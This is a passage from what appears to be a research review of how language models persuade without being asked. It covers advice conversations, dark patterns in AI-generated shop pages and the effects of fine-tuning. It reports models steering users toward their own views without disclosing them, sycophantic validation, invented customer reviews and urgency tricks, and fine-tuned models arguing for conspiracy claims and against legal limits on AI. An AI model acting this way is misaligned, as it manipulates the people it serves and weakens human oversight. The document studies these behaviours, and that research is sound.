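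Other research suggests that models do use more tactics in the same amount of text. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared human and model replies to 1,000 Reddit posts from people seeking support, looking for ten tactics such as validating feelings, paraphrasing and giving advice. The human comments were slightly longer, averaging 183 words, but contained about 3.9 tactics per 100 words, compared with 5.5 to 10 in replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. These tactics express empathy and only some of them are on persuasion lists, so the result supports the audit indirectly.

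The results also depend on which human writers the models are compared with, since there is no single human profile to match. In an earlier part of the same research, paid writers with a background in psychology used about 5.2 tactics per 100 words, much closer to the 6.6 to 7.1 of the models in that comparison. Only 17.2% of the paid writers' replies mentioned their own experiences, compared with 68.2% of the Reddit comments and none of the replies from the models in the first comparison. The frequencies of the ten tactics correlated at only 0.37 between the two human groups, but at 0.85 to 0.89 between older and newer versions of the same models.

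Selecting the most upvoted comments narrows the human sample further. van Nuenen argues that voters on r/relationship_advice favor blunt, morally certain advice to leave a partner. On 153 posts where the commenters largely agreed that the person should leave, models recommended leaving about half as often as the top comments did. A random sample of comments might contain fewer threats and less pressure, but also more jokes and short remarks with no tactic, so using one could raise or lower the 63.4% figure.

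Finally, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label both sets of texts, but set its temperature to 0 for the model turns and 1 for the comments, because each setting had scored best on that type of text. The classifier was less accurate on the comments. If it missed more tactics there, the real gap is smaller than the published one. Gemini also labelled its own conversations along with those of its four competitors, and the researchers didn't test whether this made a difference.

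### Without logic and evidence

Many readers would not call an explanation of gluten intolerance persuasion. If we therefore exclude logical appeals and evidence, the published figures give only a range for the share of model turns that contained a persuasion tactic. Framing appeared in 34.3% of turns, so the share is at least that high, and it could be close to 100%.

At most 63.4% of the human comments used a tactic other than logical appeals and evidence. At most 22.6% contained only a logical appeal. If Poungpeth and colleagues list their most common tactics in order, evidence appeared in fewer than 19.6% of model turns and therefore in fewer than 8.4% of comments, which leaves at least 32% of comments with another tactic. The ranges for models and people overlap, so these figures don't establish that models use the other tactics in more of their texts. Anyone with the labels could check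 by recounting without logical appeals and evidence.

Models and people still differ in the individual tactics they use. Models use more framing, reflective questions, encouragement and alliance building, while people use more negative emotion and testimony. The models' approach looks more like the manner of a counsellor or a patient teacher than a sales pitch. Asking people to examine their own reasons may even protect their judgement. Of the tactics that models use more, framing is the most worrying because it can push a reader towards a conclusion without giving a reason, but the label also covers kindly optimism.

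In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), real people discussed contested motions with models. With participants who changed their minds, the models most often asked probing questions, such as what the person thought. Logical appeals were also among the most common tactics. The audit found the same two habits with a simulated user, though its list of tactics and its setting were different.

### Advice that favours the model's own view

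Counting tactics doesn't show which side they support, because an assistant could use the same three logical appeals to help a user test an idea or to talk the user out of it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured the direction of advice instead. They asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, 220 questions with no agreed answer.

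They first made each model choose a side. In a new conversation, a user then said which side they were leaning towards and asked for help thinking it through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that it favoured the side the tested model had chosen. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the score when the user leans the other way, then

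$$\text{own influence} = \frac{s_{\text{own}} + s_{\text{other}}}{2}, \qquad \text{ask influence} = \frac{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

High ask influence means the model follows the user, and high own influence means it pushes its own view. On one question, whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen "acceptable". Its replies scored 1.5 for a user who agreed and 2.0 for one who disagreed, so its own influence was 1.75 and its ask influence was −0.25. Both replies offered to test the user's view and moved towards saying the question is generally fine.

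When a user disagreed with the model's choice, 46% of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model never said it had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view most often, in 42% of such replies. All six models pushed their own views more than four times harder on moral questions than on public policy.

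These replies would probably contain many of the audit's most common tactics, since one-sided advice usually gives reasons. That is a good reason not to dismiss logical appeals altogether. But every user in the test stated a preference, each type of request had only one wording, and nobody checked the automated scores against human labels.

The evidence is mixed on whether these tactics change people's minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with models shifted opinions even when the models had no explicit instructions to persuade. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject allowed, and it moved their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.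 Because the chatbot was following instructions, the experiment did not test spontaneous tactics.

### Do the differences come from training?

Poungpeth and colleagues infer from the differences between developers that persuasive habits are not an inevitable result of how language models are built. They attribute the differences to training data, reinforcement learning and other decisions made after pretraining. This is plausible, but the audit tested only one model from each developer. The five models probably differ in size, design and pretraining text as well as in later training, and they may also differ in what they predict an "AI" would say next. The comparison can't separate these causes.

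All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side almost perfectly when asked, with an average "ask influence" score of 3.87 out of 4. But when users asked for help thinking through a public policy question, three of the models mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more than the others, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. A lack of ability can't explain these differences, so they conclude that training produced them, deliberately or not.

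That conclusion could apply to any stage of training, including pretraining, and it doesn't show that anyone at the companies chose how assertive the advice should be. Comparisons with base models and copies saved during training could narrow down the stage. Experiments that change only the fine-tuning data, such as the one in which Chang and colleagues increased unprompted advocacy, are better evidence about causes.

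A developer's models can also change a great deal from one version to the next. In the research by Gueorguieva and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96.0% of its replies and GPT-4o in 55.2%. The posts and the labelling method changed too, so the new model may not account for the whole drop. But the drop is much larger than any of the differences between developers that the audit highlights, and a profile of one model may not describe its successor.

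Models that use different tactics may still have similar influence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports a study of conversations about policy, with 4,088 American participants. It found no significant overall difference between models in how they affected people's beliefs.

### Paraphrasing and editing

Paraphrasing offers another test of unprompted persuasion, because each paraphrase can be compared with the original text. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to paraphrase about 200 short texts, without mentioning persuasion. To score the results, they trained a program on 2,697 pairs of texts. For each pair, three people had judged which text sounded more persuasive and by how much.

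All five models made the texts less persuasive on average. Human judges confirmed this for Llama 3, rating the originals as more persuasive by an average of 1.13 on a scale that went up to 3. The researchers had deliberately chosen persuasive texts, such as clickbait, propaganda and requests for donations, and almost any rewording of an extreme headline is likely to be milder. The result therefore doesn't show whether models also tone down ordinary prose.

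The effect also depended on the role the researchers gave the model. When they told Llama 3 it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its paraphrases were typically more persuasive than the originals, even though they asked only for a paraphrase. A company's instructions could therefore make an editing tool's output more persuasive without mentioning persuasion.

Later studies of rewriting mostly found changes in the other direction. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that models shortened arguments but made them more coherent and persuasive. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions changed emotional wording by less than 5%. The models' versions also used more analytical language.

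These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2024 finding. A model might pull every text towards its own usual style, which would tone down clickbait and make a plain student essay more forceful. The methods also differ, since Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive a text sounded and Abdulhai and colleagues counted types of words. Having the same models edit both kinds of text and scoring the results the same way would test the style explanation.

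Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model used more statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. The heavy users' essays were also more often neutral, so a text can use more of these tactics even when it takes a weaker position.

Editing by a model can make even a finished text less personal. When Abdulhai and colleagues requested minimal edits to the student essays, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models reduced the writer's first-person presence when given general requests to improve personal stories. Someone who asks a model to tidy up an appeal based on their own experience may get back a more polished text with less of the personal testimony that made it persuasive.

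## Tactics in the shop pages that models write

In the advice conversations, models rarely or never put users under time pressure. Online shops do it openly, so a generated shop page is a better place to look for such tactics. If a user requests a checkout page without mentioning any tactic, any countdown timer in the result is the model's own addition. Researchers have also surveyed real shops, so generated pages can be compared with human-made pages of the same type. According to the formula that links page type to tactic rate, a model that faithfully copied its training text would use each tactic about as often as real pages of that type do.

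### Deceptive designs on real shopping sites

A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface feature that steers users against their own interests. In 2024, Colin Gray and colleagues combined 11 earlier lists by academics and regulators into an ontology, which here means a list arranged in levels. It has five broad strategies at the top and more specific patterns below them:

- Social engineering uses social pressure or common biases to get people to comply.
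- Interface interference uses the look or wording of a page to favour certain choices.
- Forced action makes people complete an extra step, such as registering, before they can go on.
- Obstruction makes an action, such as cancelling, harder than it needs to be.
- Sneaking hides or delays information that people would want.

Most tactics on psychologists' lists fall under social engineering. On a shop page, scarcity might appear as "Only 3 left in stock" and social proof as "35 people added this item to cart". Urgency puts a deadline on a decision with, for example, a countdown timer or a warning that the cart is about to expire. Confirmshaming words a refusal to make the shopper feel foolish for choosing it, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price".

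These examples come from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), the largest survey of such designs on real shops. The researchers' crawler visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and tried to check out. It saved the text of each page in small pieces. Software grouped similar pieces, and the researchers read through the groups for suspicious wording. They found 1,818 deceptive designs on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%). Low-stock messages were the most common (632 instances), followed by countdown timers (393), notices about other customers' activity (313) and confirmshaming (169).

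A design on this list can be truthful, since a shop may really have three pairs left. To check for false claims, Mathur and colleagues revisited some of the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 were false, because the timer restarted or the offer continued after it ran out. Only 17 low-stock messages were demonstrably false, most of them because the stock number fell on a fixed schedule.

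The 11.1% figure is a minimum. The crawler searched only text, so it could not detect a greyed-out button, and it did not visit home pages or sign-up pages. The survey also predates chat assistants, so none of these designs came from one.

### Asking ChatGPT for more sales

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people play a developer at a small, fictitious shoe company with its own sneaker, "The Schu". Ten of them asked ChatGPT for a product page that showed The Schu alongside other brands, then asked it in two further rounds to make customers more likely to prefer The Schu. The other ten asked for a checkout process with a newsletter sign-up, then asked in two further rounds for more sign-ups.

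Participants wrote the requests in their own words. The researchers discarded any session in which someone mentioned a specific page element, told ChatGPT to make a change like enlarging or highlighting it, or used a word such as "force". A typical request was "we need to get more people to buy our product".

Only six of the 20 first pages contained a deceptive design. All six used interface interference, such as giving The Schu the most prominent position. None of the first pages used scarcity, urgency or social proof. After the two requests for better results, all 20 pages had at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts (18 instances), visual prominence (17), testimonials (11) and limited-time messages (11). The shop had no customers, and ChatGPT made up the customer reviews.

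A request for more sales is a request to influence shoppers, even if it doesn't specify a method. Krauß and colleagues call the requests neutral, but one participant whose session they kept asked ChatGPT to "make people more tempted to sign up". So the tactics on the final pages are not spontaneous in the sense used for the advice conversations. The first pages are closer to a test of spontaneous use, and they contained very few tactics.

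A sales goal brought out the classic sales tactics, but the page type alone did not. ChatGPT's explanations suggest one reason. In one session it described its changes as using "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof (reviews), and discount offers". This wording is typical of marketing guides rather than shop pages. ChatGPT may have been following sales advice learned from such guides as well as imitating shops, but the study cannot separate the two.

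ChatGPT gave one faint warning in the 20 conversations, saying that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". Most participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised moral concerns about fake reviews or pressure on customers.

The researchers also gave five participants' prompts to two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. ChatGPT's finished pages contained 30 deceptive designs, Claude's contained 22 and Gemini's contained five. Three of the five sets of prompts came from the sessions in which ChatGPT had produced the most deceptive designs, so the comparison doesn't show that it was the worst of the three. Gemini also sometimes suggested changes without putting them into the page.

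### A larger test with 1,080 components

Twenty pages are too few to show which parts of a shop are most affected. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead had models produce single components, such as a search panel, a shopping cart or a form for cancelling a membership. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer models. Each model produced 15 kinds of component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components.

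Each model also had to explain how the component looked, what would trigger it and what users could do with it. Four people with interaction design backgrounds labelled the results using the ontology, and at least two checked each component. They counted a design only if two labellers agreed on it.

Of the 1,080 components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design and 330 contained two or more. The rate depended heavily on the kind of component:

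| Component | Share with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Banner with current deals | 100% |
| Membership sign-up | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 81.9% |
| Order tracking | 6.9% |
| Search panel | 5.6% |

The models differed less, from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A third of the components came from a prompt that didn't mention anyone's interests, and 52.5% of these had a deceptive design. This is the best estimate of how often models produce such designs without a sales goal. When Chen and colleagues added nine business goals to the prompt, such as maximising revenue and keeping shoppers from abandoning their carts, the rate rose to 68.3%. When they instead added seven rules of good usability, it was 46.7%, but the difference from 52.5% is small enough to be due to chance.

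With no sales goal, over half of these components had a deceptive design, compared with only six of ChatGPT's 20 first pages. Much of the gap probably comes from what the labellers counted. The most common design, with 226 instances, was colour used to encourage an action, such as a red button that, according to the model's output, would "create urgency". Another 114 instances involved missing information, often the lack of a privacy policy on a form that collected email addresses. Many people would call a red button ordinary marketing, and a missing policy may be an oversight in a component that a developer still has to add to a site.

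The models' explanations also affected the count. A sign-up form looks harmless by itself, but the labellers recorded forced registration if the form couldn't be closed and the model wrote that it would pop up after a shopper added something to the cart. The explanations can therefore reveal problems that a picture would not show. However, the researchers had asked what triggers each component, and that question could lead a model to add a pop-up that it would not otherwise have included.

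A membership cancellation form is a clearer case, because identifying the tactics doesn't depend on a judgement about colour. The models often listed everything the customer would lose, and some provided a button to pause the membership but no way to cancel it.

### Prompts that reduce deceptive designs

Chen and colleagues then tried three more instructions on six kinds of component, using only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first was to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second described in six rules what such designs do. The third gave 12 rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control". They generated 72 components with each instruction and compared them with the matching ones from the earlier test.

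| Instruction | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 54.2% |
| Avoid deceptive designs | 18 | 17 | 48.6% |
| Rules describing deception | 17 | 16 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 17 | 11 | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt had the lowest rate, 15.3 points below the rate with no instruction. But the differences between the prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so the ranking could be due to chance. All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count fell by half, while DeepSeek's did not change.

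If the effect on Gemini is real, the prompt may have worked partly because its rules covered the faults that the labellers were counting. The rule about calm users led to neutral colours, and the privacy rule explicitly requires the information that was often missing. An instruction to avoid deception, by contrast, depends on the model classifying a bright button or a missing policy as deceptive.

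### Do models copy the mix on real shops?

Chen and colleagues sorted the 2019 survey's types into the same ontology as their components, then compared the strategies in the two. The table gives the number of instances.

| Strategy | Real shopping sites | Model-written components |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 1,654 | 149 |
| Interface interference | 101 | 671 |
| Forced action | 6 | 167 |
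| Obstruction | 31 | 37 |
| Sneaking | 26 | 37 |
| Total | 1,818 | 1,061 |

Social engineering made up 91.0% of the instances on real sites but 14.0% of those in the models' components, while interface interference made up 5.6% and 63.2%, respectively. If models simply reproduced the frequencies on real shop pages, the two mixes should be similar. The prompt's instruction to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website" should also have encouraged copying. The models therefore appear to have learned the designs from somewhere, but not how often shops use them.

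These percentages are less comparable than they look, mainly because the two teams searched for different things. A search of text can find "Only 3 left" but not a red button or a missing privacy policy. Without the 226 uses of colour and the 114 cases of missing information, social engineering would make up 149 of the remaining 721 instances, or 21%. That is still far below 91%, but many of the other instances also depend on appearance or on a missing close button. If a text search had missed all the interface interference, forced action and obstruction, the share would be 149 of 186, or 80%. The components could therefore be very different from real shops or fairly similar to them, depending on how much a text search would catch.

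A tactic's share of the designs found may also not reflect how often it occurs. The models produced about 14 instances of social engineering per 100 components, and the survey found about 15 per 100 sites. A site has many components, so models may use these tactics more densely than real shops do, even though the tactics make up a smaller share of the designs found in the models' output.

The two samples also cover different parts of a shop. Four of the 15 components were for accounts or memberships, where forced action was most common, and the survey's crawler didn't visit account pages. The models also could not use JavaScript, the code that makes a timer count down or a notice pop up, but this explains little of the gap. Without countdown timers and activity notices, social engineering would still make up 85% of the instances on real sites.

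Asking for isolated components probably matters more, because a shopping cart lacks the obvious place for a testimonial that a full product page has. Krauß and colleagues, whose participants asked for whole pages, counted 55 instances of social engineering and 36 of interface interference. Their sales goal and their broad definition of deception, which included discounts, both raised the social engineering count. Still, models do not always use visual tricks more often than social pressure.

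A model could also learn from shops without matching how often each design appears in them. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, a paper on people who describe a website to a model instead of writing the code, Shin, Gao and colleagues note that generative AI often reproduces the dominant style in its training data. If 60% of real deal banners were red, a model that copied frequencies would make 60% of its banners red, while one that always chose the most typical design would make all of them red. Always choosing the most typical design would fit the models' deal banners, all 72 of which had a deceptive design, although nobody has measured how many real banners have one.

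The survey may also be the wrong baseline, because models learn to write web pages from code, including templates and tutorials, as well as from the text of live shops. Outside companies often supply the activity notices, and Mathur and colleagues identified 22 of these companies. A shop's own code may therefore contain only a link to the supplier's software, and a model could be trained on thousands of such pages without the messages that customers see.

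In a fairer comparison, the same people would label real and generated pages without knowing which were which. Both sets would contain whole pages with working scripts and have the same mix of page types. If the large difference in strategies remained, that would be good evidence against simple copying, but it would not show which training stage caused the difference.

### Product pitches and donation appeals

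Much of the commercial text that models write is ordinary copy, such as product descriptions, sales emails and fundraising letters. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted the persuasion tactics in such text when the prompt simply requested a product description or an announcement of an appeal. The closest studies used prompts that requested persuasion, so they can show which tactics a model uses most, but not whether it would try to persuade without being asked.

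Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, compared short donation appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by people. In their first experiment, the model and 16 students trained in behavioural science received the same instructions to write a persuasive post of up to 280 characters for a cancer charity. Both could use emotional language. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote the human appeals, with a cash prize for the ones that raised the most.

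The model's appeals were more positive in tone than those of either group, by over one standard deviation, and contained more moral language. Negative tone hardly differed. Since the students had the same instructions, the extra positivity seems to come from the model rather than the task. The result also resembles that of the advice conversations, in which people used more negative emotion than models did. But Caffier and colleagues counted kinds of words, so their results don't show whether the model used more social proof or urgency. They suggest that the model may have learned such methods from fundraising appeals in its training data, but they did not test this.

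The model's posts also raised slightly more money. In the first experiment, each of its posts received an average of 14.2% of a reader's ten-cent bonus, compared with 12.7% for a student's post. The researchers did not test whether the positive tone caused the difference.

Invented claims seem to be much rarer when a model has facts to work from. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches from real Amazon descriptions of electronics. Before the two models had any further training, 0.91% of the pitches by Qwen3 8B and 2.28% of those by Llama 3.1 8B misrepresented the product, as judged by GPT-4o. ChatGPT had no reviews or sales figures for the fictitious shoe shop, so it had to make up any it used. The difference may therefore come more from the task than from the models, and El and Zou had also told their models to be truthful. With rates this low,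 many of the pitches GPT-4o flagged could be false alarms.

A pitch can favour a product without saying anything false about it. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote certain books, the models used superlatives and emotional language for the promoted books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. Social proof was 33 points more common, but outright fabrication was only 3 points more common. The models also wrote about 67 more words on each promoted book and often gave the alternatives flat, uninviting descriptions. Someone who labelled only the promoted descriptions would find the superlatives but miss the neglect of the other books. To detect such neglect in ordinary product copy, a researcher would have to ask a model to describe several competing products and compare the descriptions.

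## What instruction tuning and fine-tuning change

Most of the advice, shop pages and sales copy discussed so far came from finished models. Some developers also publish the base model and copies saved after each later training stage, so researchers can see what those stages changed.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the 40 techniques in a model's replies to ordinary questions before and after instruction tuning. The closest studies measure reassurance, agreement with the user, or the tactics in propaganda that a model wrote on request.

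### Reassurance before and after fine-tuning

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three families of open models through their released stages. In one test, each version answered 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply emotionally validated the user. Emotional validation resembles the reassurance in the reply to the student with depression and overlaps with "affirmation" and "encouragement" on the list of 40 techniques. The table gives the percentage of replies that validated the user.

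| Model | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | After fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0 | 36.9 | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.4 | 47.1 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9 | 43.9 | 64.9 | 60.7 |

The rate in human replies was 19.3%. Most of the models' increase happened during fine-tuning. Later stages, including preference training, changed the rate by at most about six percentage points, raising it for Olmo 3 and lowering it for the other two.

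The base models' rates are uncertain because these models were continuing a plain question-and-answer text, and many of the continuations were malformed. Excluding those raises the rates, but the filter also removed replies that didn't address the user's situation, and this may favour sympathetic replies. Even the higher rates are at least 20 points below those of the fine-tuned versions.

The increase was larger for people who probably needed criticism. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The base models validated 5% to 10% of them and the fine-tuned versions 56% to 74%, compared with about 7% for human replies.

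Fine-tuning had less effect on some other kinds of agreement. The base models already accepted the user's framing of a problem in 80% to 86% of their advice, and fine-tuning raised this to between 90% and 96%. When pressed to accept a wrong answer to a maths or medical question, fine-tuned versions gave up a correct answer less often than base models, at 51% to 61% of the time compared with 59% to 78%.

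The fine-tuning examples are a plausible source of the extra reassurance. The models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the most sycophantic fine-tuning examples, as measured by activation patterns, often contained words such as "glad" and "pleased". However, many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other companies' models that had already gone through preference training. Fine-tuning may therefore have copied a habit that preference training first produced in another model.

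### Giving way to users and experts

Whether a base model changes its answer when a user disagrees depends partly on what the user says. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers after a plain objection, but Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time when the user named an alternative answer. The rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* always named a wrong answer, and some also cited an invented journal article, which may be why the base models in that paper switched so often.

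Yao and colleagues found that later training made every model they could compare more likely to drop its answer after a plain objection. In the Tülu 3 series, this tendency was strongest right after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. These results suggest that later training can create a tendency that the base model largely lacks, although Huang and Cai's results for most model series suggest the opposite.

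Yao and colleagues compared pairs of claims, such as one from a professor and one from an unreliable stranger, to see which moved each model's answer more. The finished model ranked the pair in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases, but the strength of the effect often changed. In the base models, a professor's endorsement multiplied the odds of an answer by about 2.7 compared with merely mentioning that answer. The factor was roughly 7 to 55 in the finished OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, while it hardly changed in the Llama models.

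*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that early attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) in Llama 3.1 8B contributed more to agreeing with the user after instruction tuning. The ten early heads that contributed most in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the heads that were strongest in the tuned model. Across the early heads more generally, effects were about a third larger after tuning.

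Later training also seems to determine which questions a model changes its answer to under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for finished models from related models, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Predicting from the base model removed no more than 15% for any of the six finished models compared.

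If persuasion tactics develop in the same way, two assistants built on the same base model could appeal to fear equally often but in different conversations, one when users ask about their health and the other when they ask about money. Comparing their average rates would not reveal this difference.

### Turning tactics up or down

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, counted individual tactics before and after fine-tuning. They started with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and explicitly asked it for propaganda, so the tactics were not spontaneous. They paired propagandistic and neutral articles on 1,000 claims from the news, then trained the model in three ways to write neutral ones.

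The researchers asked each version for propaganda on 250 new claims. A classifier counted name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. A second classifier labelled each article as propaganda or not.

| Training | Tactics per article | Articles classed as propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24.1 | 77% |
| Fine-tuning on the neutral articles | 5.7 | 14% |
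| Direct preference optimisation | 5.3 | 28% |
| ORPO | 1.8 | 10% |

ORPO trains a model to imitate the preferred article and penalizes it for the rejected one. It reduced the number of tactics per article to below 2.6, the figure for the original model's non-propaganda writing. Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles and classed at most one as propaganda, so the model does not seem to have merely switched to tactics that the classifier misses.

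In the table, direct preference optimisation left slightly fewer tactics per article than ordinary fine-tuning but twice as many articles classed as propaganda, so a count of tactics isn't a complete measure of persuasion. The researchers tested the models with only one prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish that any version lost the ability to write propaganda. The models may instead have learned to respond to that kind of request in a neutral style they already had.

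Punctuation is a simpler example of a habit that training can strengthen or weaken. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found four em dashes in 8,186 words from Llama 3.1 8B's base model and none in 9,241 words from its instruction-tuned version. But GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, about three times the average in a sample of published essays. Freeburg infers that later training increased the habit in GPT-4.1, but nobody outside the company can check this because the base model isn't public.

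The differences that Poungpeth and colleagues found between developers' models could arise in the same way.

### Testing for persuasion without a request

Chang and colleagues changed a model's training and then measured how often it tried to persuade without being asked. Their test, UnPromptedAPE, adapts the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) by Kowal and colleagues. APE gives the model a claim and instructions to persuade a user of it "as if your life depends on it". UnPromptedAPE removes the instruction to persuade and doesn't specify which side the model should take.

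A simulated user begins by rejecting or doubting the claim, which still gives the model the topic and the user's opinion. Another model then judges whether the reply tries to move the user towards the claim. The test therefore shows only how a model responds when someone disagrees with a claim, not how often it persuades in ordinary conversation.

The 600 claims fall into six categories:

- Benign facts are true and harmless.
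- Benign opinions are matters of taste, such as whether fresh juice is better than bottled juice.
- Conspiracy claims promote conspiracy theories.
- Controversial claims concern disputed issues, such as whether abortion should be illegal.
- Claims that undermine control include the view that AI should not have to obey legal limits.
- Non-controversially harmful claims recommend acts that almost everyone condemns, such as kidnapping and torture.

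Chang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They call the unmodified model the "base model", but it had already been instruction-tuned. Their experiments therefore show how further training changes an assistant, but don't measure what the model learned in pretraining.

### Steering the model's persona

Before fine-tuning anything, Chang and colleagues tried steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes but leaves its training alone. They found activation patterns for three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination (making things up). They then added each pattern to the model's activations:

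$$h_{\ell} \leftarrow h_{\ell} + \alpha v_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, $v_{\ell}$ is the persona's pattern at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that pattern is applied. The researchers steered layers 15, 20 and 25 separately, then steered every layer at once.

The model took on the intended personas, but its attempts to persuade did not change consistently. The hallucinating persona raised attempts on conspiracy claims from 24% to 28% in one version, while attempts in most other categories fell slightly. A pattern for persuasion itself, built from 36 pairs of replies where only one reply in each pair attempted to persuade, did no better.

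This doesn't rule out a link between a model's persona and its use of persuasion. Even steering with the pattern for persuasion had no reliable effect, so steering may have been a weak way to change this behaviour at the strengths tested.

### Fine-tuning on "evil" replies and on harmless arguments

Fine-tuning had much larger effects. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues trained the model on stereotypically evil replies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. In another, they trained it on 1,014 arguments from a collection that Anthropic had assembled to study persuasion. The full collection had 1,294 arguments about 56 claims on fairly uncontentious topics, but they removed 280 that were deliberately deceptive.

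The table gives the percentage of replies that tried to persuade the user of the claim. Where Chang and colleagues describe a change without a figure, the table shows only its direction. A dash means they give neither.

| Category | Original model | After "evil" replies | After harmless arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign facts | 91% | 6% | higher |
| Benign opinions | 59% | – | 72% |
| Conspiracy claims | 23% | 70% | 59% |
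| Controversial claims | 78% | lower | 77% |
| Undermining control | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Non-controversially harmful | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The fall from 91% to 6% on benign facts is a bad result, because the user doubts something true and an attempt to persuade them is usually a helpful correction. Chang and colleagues suggest that the "evil" model was arguing for falsehoods instead. But the test counts only persuasion towards the claim, so it can't distinguish a model that argued against a fact from one that stopped discussing it.

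The results for harmless arguments are more relevant to ordinary developers, who might train a model to sell products or encourage healthy habits. Although the training examples contained no conspiracy theories, the model's attempts to persuade users of them more than doubled. This may be because every example paired a user's claim with a one-sided argument for it, leaving the model with no examples of replies that weighed both sides.

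The fine-tuned model's replies suggest that it learned a general tendency to take a side and applied it to topics outside its training examples. When a user doubted that fresh juice tasted better, the original model replied that tastes differ and that bottled juice is convenient, while the fine-tuned model insisted that fresh juice was better. When a user supported legal limits on AI, the original model discussed balance, while the fine-tuned model argued that regulation can hold back progress.

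The model kept most of its restraint on the worst claims. If the 600 claims are evenly divided among the categories, the increase from 0% to 4% is about four replies, so a few mistakes by the judge could account for much of it.

Chang and colleagues tested one model with one random seed, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training with a different seed. They used only one set of harmless arguments, and no human checked the judge's decisions. Removing deliberately deceptive arguments also doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones were true.

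The researchers also didn't include a comparison with neutral training, such as fine-tuning another copy of the model on balanced answers about the same 56 claims. If that copy had also promoted more conspiracy theories, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, not the arguments.

The test also doesn't count individual tactics. The fine-tuned model might have used more statistics, more appeals to fear, or the same mix of tactics in a larger number of one-sided replies. For controversial claims, persuasion could even increase while the rate stays stable, because the test leaves out arguments against the claim.

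### An experiment with 835 readers

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning on persuasive arguments changes what readers believe. The study used the same Anthropic collection as Chang and colleagues, but its model had already been trained on web pages promoting conspiracy theories.

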